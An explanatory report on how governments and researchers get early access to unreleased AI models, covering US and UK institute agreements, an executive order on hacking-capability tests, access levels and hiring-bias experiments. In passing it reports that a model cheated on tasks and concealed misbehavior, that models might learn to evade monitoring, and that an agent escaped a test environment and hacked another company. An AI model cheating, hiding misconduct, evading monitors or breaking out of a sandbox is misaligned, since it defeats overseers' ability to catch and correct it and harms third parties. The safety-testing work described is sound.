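# Early access to AI models for outside testers: government agreements, researcher programs and the place of bias research

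## What early access to an AI model is, and who the outside testers are

Pre-deployment access is permission for someone outside an AI developer to test a model before its public release. Developers grant it only to some people and organizations, and other outsiders must work with models already available to the public.

CAISI, a testing body at the US Department of Commerce, has early access to models under agreements with leading developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the federal standards agency. Developers frequently provide versions with "reduced or removed safeguards". Safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a public model from answering harmful requests, and without them testers can measure what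 the model is able to do.

University researchers can get more modest access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, invites researchers to apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through its programming interface (the connection that lets a researcher's own software send it thousands of questions). The credits expire after 12 months and cover only models that anyone can already buy. Researchers must still follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies. OpenAI lists fairness among the subjects it wants them to study, whereas the Commerce Department's testers work on national security.

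### From finished training to release

During training, a developer saves successive copies of the model, called checkpoints. Once a checkpoint is close to final, the developer runs its own tests, adjusts the safeguards, often lets its staff use the model, and eventually puts it on sale.

Most pre-deployment testing happens after a model reaches a near-final checkpoint and before it goes on sale. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at this stage. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Individual researchers have occasionally had early access too. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to use forthcoming models, including o3-mini, for safety research only.

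A limited preview sometimes comes next. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners approved by the US government, with broad access to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). A preview lets partners use a model early but does not necessarily give them permission to test it. At general release, anyone with an account can examine the model, with or without credits.

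Since late 2026, a few outside groups have also become involved before training ends. In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that it had named no partner and set no access terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms during training, evaluations and internal use.

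*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to let outside testers in before a model's release. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in time can change the developer's decision to release. The safeguards on a commercial product hide the upper limit of what the model can do. Caps on customer requests can also leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

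Only a tester's influence on the release decision strictly depends on timing. A developer could provide a version with safeguards removed, or lift the caps, a month after launch, and the US agreements provide for assessment both before and after release. Whatever else a late tester loses depends on what the developer is willing to share.

Late testers also have advantages. They examine the product that people actually use, which may differ considerably from the version tested early. They can put the same questions to competing companies' models without needing permission from any of those companies. They are freer to publish, too. Under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish work based on them.

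Ordinary pre-release tests cannot answer some questions about a model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehavior, but METR was somewhat reassured because the behavior was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might have improved, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The need for such access is an argument for the embedded teams.

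### Model access, information and time

Two testers who both have "access" to a model may be able to do very different things with it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has.

For model access they use a scale of black, grey and white boxes, drawing on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

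- With black-box access a tester sends the model requests and sees what comes back. A tester might ask how to break into a certain kind of server, and read the reply.
- With grey-box access the tester also sees some of the internals. One example is the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If the model refused the server question, the tester could see whether the refusal was nearly certain or only slightly likelier than an answer.
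- With white-box access the tester can see and alter everything inside. The tester could find the internal activity that accompanies refusals, suppress it, and ask about the server again.

Information covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. These details affect what a tester can conclude. For example, a tester who knows the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) can better judge whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to.

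How much of this access a tester can use depends on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tools and cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK government's institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

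The paper then combines the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including safeguards-removed versions, checkpoints and chain of thought | Minimal: system prompt, topics excluded from training, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
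| AL2 | Grey-box: output probabilities, responses of safety filters, further training on the tester's own data | Substantial: detailed methods of the developer's tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view and control of the internals | Comprehensive: breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

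By this measure, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 testers did not meet the time requirement for even the lowest level. At the top of the scale, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who, as of January 2026, had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

On this scale, access to a model with its safeguards removed still counts as black-box if the tester can only question the model. A government institute with such access and a graduate student with API credits may therefore both have "black-box access", a label that omits most of the difference between them.

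### Dangerous-capability tests and bias tests

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper for dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI describes a 2025 test in which it asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts scored how useful the guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. The public version would have been a poor substitute because it might have refused. A refusal shows that the safeguards work, but not whether the model could have answered without them, which matters if somebody later finds a way around them.

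A bias test measures whether a model treats or portrays groups of people differently without good reason. Suppose a tester sends a model the same application for an office coordinator job twice, changing only the name from Emily to Lakisha, and asks each time whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. If the model picks Emily and rejects Lakisha, nothing in the application except the name can explain the difference.

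One such pair proves little, so researchers test thousands. Social scientists first used this method, called a correspondence experiment, on human employers. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied it to language models, using applications for teaching jobs in a large school district, and found moderate race and gender disparities.

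In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on fourteen models, using about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for each model. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers set it to always give its most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness.

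The result depends only on pairs in which one candidate gets the interview and the other doesn't, because the rest cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White candidate got the interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

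All of this took only black-box access. The researchers used the models through commercial services after release, with no special version and no inside information. This fits with *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which drew on a literature review and interviews with AI researchers. The paper found that the access a project needs varies greatly with the kind of research, and that for many evaluations it is enough to send prompts and collect the answers.

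Explaining or repairing a bias can require more access than an API provides. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate, which had seemed to work in simplified tests, failed once they added realistic details to the hiring task. They instead located the directions in the model's internal activity that correlate with race and gender and neutralized them, which brought the bias below 2.5% in every case and typically under 1%. This method requires white-box access, which no API customer has.

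Early access would help bias measurement mainly by producing results sooner. A developer that learns before launch that its model marks down one group can correct it before any employer uses it. After launch, real applicants are harmed until someone runs the test and the developer acts on the result.

### The outside testers

Five kinds of outside tester recur.

- Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. The American one opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, AISI, was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has been the AI Security Institute since.
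- Private and non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models as their main work or as a line of business.
- Academic researchers study models from universities, often with API credits.
- Recruited specialists are people whom a developer signs up for their knowledge of a field, either to judge a model's answers or for red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful or faulty behavior.
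- Civil-society bias researchers study discriminatory behavior in AI from a non-profit, advocacy or community organization. They can at least apply for credits, since OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* admits non-profits that conduct research.

Three questions make these arrangements comparable: whom does the developer admit, on what terms, and to test for which harms?

Outside testers may get early access through a private agreement, an invitation or an open application. The terms cover which model version they can test, what information they receive, how long they have, payment and publication. Constantin reported, for instance, that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in an arrangement that places Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic. Many contracts also let the developer review, correct or withhold findings before publication.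 METR, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such a contract, reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported wider doubts about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their use of outside evaluators.

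OpenAI says its independent evaluators examine risks in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims). It lists fairness among the topics for its API credits.

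## The US government's agreements with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

No federal law requires developers to show the government a model before release, so the US institute relies on agreements for early access. It announced the first two on August 29, 2024, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since then the institute has changed its name twice, and the stated purpose of the agreements has narrowed from general safety to national security. The White House has also added a separate framework, which it keeps secret.

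### The memorandums of August 2024

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the two agreements in general terms. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements.

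Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written record of what the parties intend to do. A court would not normally enforce one. If OpenAI had released a major model without showing it to the institute first, the institute could have complained or ended the arrangement, but it probably could not have sued or imposed a fine. Whether an MOU is binding depends on its wording rather than its label, however, and an otherwise non-binding MOU often contains a few clauses that are meant to be binding, typically on confidentiality and intellectual property. Such clauses could determine whether the institute may publish a finding that a company dislikes.

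NIST withheld the texts of the agreements, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models).

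The only known terms are therefore the few sentences in the announcement. They leave open how long before release the institute would get a model, which version it would get, and who would decide that a model was "major". They also leave open whether the institute could publish its results and whether the company could review them first. Either company could probably have withdrawn without penalty, since the document is an MOU and the companies joined voluntarily. The institute probably also had some duty of confidentiality, because it was handling unreleased commercial products. The companies may also have a right to review publications, like the one OpenAI has over METR's work, but that is a guess.

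NIST wrote that the evaluations would support research "across a range of risk areas", and it linked the agreements to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included equity and civil rights among its guiding principles. That wording was broad enough to include bias testing, but the announcement does not mention bias, and the test reports the institute published later in 2024 dealt mainly with biology, hacking and software development.

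### From AI safety to national security

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department said the center would focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Observers expected the renamed institute to shift from AI safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

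On May 5, 2026, the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated MOUs. The government could thus change the purpose of the testing without going to Congress or publishing either the old or the new text.

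| | As announced in August 2024 | As announced in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with Anthropic and OpenAI continuing |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Subject | Capabilities and safety risks, in "a range of risk areas" | Capabilities and risks related to national security |
| Model version | Not stated | Frequently one with safeguards reduced or removed |
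| Evaluators | The US institute | The US institute, with evaluators from other agencies |
| Setting | Not stated | Classified environments possible |
| What the developer gets | Feedback on safety improvements | Shared information, to encourage voluntary improvements |

The 2026 announcement is more informative than the first, though much of it describes practice rather than commitments. Developers "frequently" supply models without safeguards, and evaluators from across government "may" take part. Many of these evaluators work through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements are also meant to keep the government informed about the state of international competition in AI, a purpose the 2024 announcement did not mention. An agency might want to know how good American models are at hacking both because hacking is dangerous and because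 it wants to stay ahead of China.

The institute's count of more than 40 completed evaluations includes assessments made both before and after release. The announcement does not specify how many took place early enough to influence a release.

Later in May, a web page about the new agreements disappeared from a government site, and the link then led to the institute's home page, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carried a Reuters report. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why.

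For bias research, the narrower focus on national security matters more than the missing page, because it gives the institute no obvious reason to test whether a model rates job applicants with certain names lower. The special versions the institute receives would not help much either, because tests for discrimination should use the finished product that employers use.

### What "bias" came to mean in federal policy

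Since 2025, federal AI policy has mostly used "bias" to mean political slant, where a model favors an ideology or repeats a foreign government's talking points. In the hiring experiments described earlier, the word meant treating candidates differently because of the race their names suggested.

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The plan assigned the US institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese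 Communist Party's talking points.

The other document, an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into its answers. As an example of what it aims to prevent, the order describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

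This overlaps with the older meaning of bias. The order's definition of DEI in AI includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, so it could plausibly cover a model that preferred Black applicants to equally qualified White ones, as nine of the fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' experiment did. However, the definition also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that developers should not build into a model, and those ideas motivate a good deal of civil-society research on discrimination. The order does little for outside testers, because a vendor can show compliance by handing over documents, such as its system prompt or the results of its own evaluations, and nobody outside the company has to test the model before release.

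The institute's tests for political slant have been of Chinese models. Many of these are free to download, so the institute can test them without an agreement with their developers. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, included questions on politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models in the comparison. By the following summer, the results of such work were no longer public. In a letter to the Commerce Department on August 13, 2026, Representative Khanna (2026) complained that the institute had refused to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI.

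Some members of Congress have proposed evaluations closer to bias testing in the older sense. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill about discrimination by algorithms, among proposals that would require evaluation before deployment. As of July 2026, it had not become law.

### Executive Order 14409 and the tests of hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way to access unreleased models, separate from the institute's agreements. The testing section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process.

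1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning chiefly its ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
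4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

Everything here is voluntary. The order adds that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order's 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer, though news reports have tended to describe it as a period before release. The length was a compromise of sorts, as an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

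The US institute has a smaller role in this process than its agreements might suggest. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other bodies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the institute was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

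The order is also narrower in subject than the 2026 agreements, which cover national security, including biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. A model comes under the order only because of its hacking ability, so even severe discrimination would not bring it within the order's scope.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the process could miss dangerous models even within this subject if a major developer declines to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the information to catch a mistake.

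The federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies concerned, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the proposal shows that outside checking can be compatible with secrecy.

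### A framework that only the companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and on August 3, 2026, a White House official said it was complete. Days earlier, OpenAI had reported that one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately disclose how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results.

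Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and many observers expected to read the framework. The official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that there was no plan to publish it and that only the companies in the process would see the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

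In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. The government soon produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

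On October 30 the government answered the narrower request that the two sides had agreed on. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list of withheld records includes a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026, which is presumably the framework itself.

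The government withheld those seven pages under three exemptions in the Act. One protects classified information, another protects information that a different law keeps secret, and the third mainly protects internal deliberations. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some of it later, or a few passages may have been classified all along and the remark was careless. Only officials and a few companies have read the seven pages, which shape the government's early access to the country's most capable models.

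### Whether the government decides who else may see a model

These rules could also affect outside testers. A developer that wants to show an unreleased model to METR, or to a group that studies discrimination, needs to know whether the government has a role in that decision.

The order gives the government a say only over trusted partners, and only if the developer chooses to take part. It does not ban developers from showing a model to anyone else. Allen argues that the administration now decides whose models reach the market and who may use them. This overstates the order's terms, which expressly rule out a licensing requirement.

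Allen's argument is stronger as a description of what has happened. OpenAI limited its June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the government had approved. The Congressional Research Service writes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The United States has reportedly asked developers to withhold models from Britain, too. A company that sells to the government and fears new regulation may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request.

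None of this shows that the government keeps independent testers out. METR tested the same model before its general release, so the government-approved preview did not prevent private testing. But that was in June, before officials had finished the framework. Since August, only the participants have been able to check whether the framework restricts other testers.

The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for selecting trusted partners and wants NIST to write some, based on what a partner does. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify, Axios reported. Under the order, partners get early access to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company easily fits that description, but a civil-rights organization that wants to test how a model treats job applicants would fit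 only if officials read "secure innovation" very broadly.

Some of the objections come from people who want faster AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in June that limiting access to the most advanced American models could undercut the president's own strategy for competing with China, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Sacks is concerned about American companies' position in the market, but if his side won and models reached the public sooner, researchers who depend on public access would also get them sooner.

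### The dispute over the institute's independence

The institute stopped publishing its evaluations that same summer. Gizmodo, again following the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in June that administration officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop. It was expected to continue testing models and sharing the results inside the government. On June 30, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reports. Khanna asked the Commerce Department about them in August.

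The institute also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April and served only days. His successor, Chris Fall, served a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Fall resigned, whereas Khanna cites public reporting that the White House ousted him. The head of NIST has been acting director since Fall left.

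In September the institute's name changed again or was about to change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October news reports were calling the institute CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The dispute about independence began in October with a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The same article said that Lutnick had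 invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, so the move would have formalized influence they already had.

Two days later, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. On November 8, the Associated Press wrote that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

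Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might politicize decisions affecting matters as serious as bioweapons, and that it might have CAISSI's findings softened or suppressed to please the technology industry. The AP report contrasts CAISSI with the government's car-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISSI can test AI models, but it no longer publishes its data and has no power to set national standards. The companies have promised to police themselves under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact from September that also provides for outside auditors.

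Others argue that closeness to the president could help CAISSI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument because CAISSI has a small budget and controls little of the June order. An institute that the president's advisers consult every week might influence a release decision more than one that sends them reports from another department. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

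The critics' case also has a weakness. CAISI was never independent of the executive branch, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. It stopped publishing months before the planned move, so being in Commerce did not protect it.

Publication would protect it better than its position within the government. When the institute published its DeepSeek evaluation, anyone could download the models and repeat the tests. Outsiders cannot do that with an unreleased American model, and they now have no report to compare with the product that is later sold. If officials softened a finding, anyone outside the government and the company would find it very hard to notice.

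## The UK institute's access to unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

Britain began asking AI companies for early access in 2023, more than a year before the US institute signed its first agreements. The UK institute has since tested dozens of models, some before release, but it depends on the consent of developers and, as became clear in 2026, of the US government.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

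In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. It was unclear what the companies would share, according to Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*. "Priority access" could mean testing a model before release, or only getting it ahead of other customers once it was on sale.

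Sunak made a bigger claim that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, announcing a "landmark agreement" for governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. The companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor. There were eight of them, according to a news article quoted in the discussion below a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

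Sunak's government launched the institute at the same summit, with a plan to test new models before and after release. In the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, executives at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all welcomed the institute, but none promised to give it a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, looked forward to "working with the Institute".

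In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding about their AI institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute describes it as an agreement to test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and "share model access". Because the agreement was between governments, it did not oblige any company to do anything.

| Date | Who announced it | Who would give access | What they would give | Written text |
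|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sunak | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | "Early or priority access" to models | None known |
| November 2023 | Sunak | Eight companies, including those three, Meta and Microsoft | Cooperation on testing before release | No agreement published |
| April 2024 | The UK and US governments | Each institute, to the other | Joint tests and shared model access | A signed memorandum |

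### The dispute over whether companies kept their word

In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had not let the institute test their models before release. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give early access, and only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

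The companies gave several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried that the tests might leak trade secrets or delay a release.

Clark's objection had some merit, since the institute was only five months old and few people had experience giving a government an unreleased model, though Google DeepMind had apparently done it. Meta's objection was more fundamental, because better testing would not have answered it. Meta was also slow to sign up in the United States, where NIST did not name it in either round of agreements.

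Some readers doubted that the companies had promised anything. One commenter on the newsletter suspected that Politico had made up the commitment or repeated a garbled rumor. The newsletter's writer replied that there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but not any specific written commitment. The writer also pointed out that the companies had not disputed the agreement when Politico asked about it. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company in talks with the British government has good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public.

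One participant in an online discussion also questioned Politico's facts. They said they had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. This is anonymous hearsay, but companies keep information about unreleased models secret, which could plausibly explain the lack of proof.

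The AI Security Institute gave its own account in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, a few weeks after the article. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". He mentioned only one such model and did not name it. He also wrote of a "testing agreement at Bletchley" and of "real engagement" from the leading companies since then.

Sunak announced an agreement and the institute's chair believed there was one, but nobody published its terms, so it is impossible to tell whether any company broke a promise. The single test that Hogarth mentioned fits Politico's account, but it also fits the possibility that a second company had just begun to share a model that was still secret. It seems clear that, half a year after Bletchley, early access was much rarer than Sunak's announcement had suggested.

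### From 16 models to more than 30

Cooperation improved later that year. In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. They counted 16 models tested in its first year, to November 2024. Within weeks the institute had also published two joint pre-release tests with its American counterpart.

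The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont, then its director (Beaumont, 2025). It has since tested others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Like the US institute's count of 40 evaluations, these totals don't show how often companies gave early access, because they include the UK institute's regular tests of models that were already public. For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Ilott and Leung explained that the results often contain sensitive material. They also said that a test by the institute does not certify that a model is safe.

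The companies had no legal obligation to do any of this. In late 2024 the British government was planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, with its role defined by an act of Parliament. This would have made it easier to work with more companies, according to Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Ilott and Leung considered it a critical step toward the power and independence the institute needed. But nearly two years later, companies' participation was still voluntary.

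Beaumont thinks developers kept working with the institute because its evaluations were rigorous and reproducible. The evaluations also showed developers weaknesses they could fix. In 2025, for example, the institute attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found dozens of weaknesses.

By the end of that year the government had memorandums with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Beaumont wrote that all of them include commitments to work with the institute, but does not mention a stronger commitment to show it every major model before release. Microsoft followed on May 5, 2026, with a partnership on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, the same day NIST announced its own agreement with the company.

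### The decision to drop bias

The government launched the institute in 2023 to explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The launch announcement also mentioned tools for checking whether a model's training data was biased.

On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

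Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That could be true only if the institute had already been doing little about bias, which Hogarth more or less confirmed when he said the focus had been on security "from the start".

Hogarth's reply describes the institute's practice more accurately than its founding aims. The tests the institute ran in April 2024 covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. However, the government had included bias at the launch, and Ilott and Leung still listed "impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests three months before the change.

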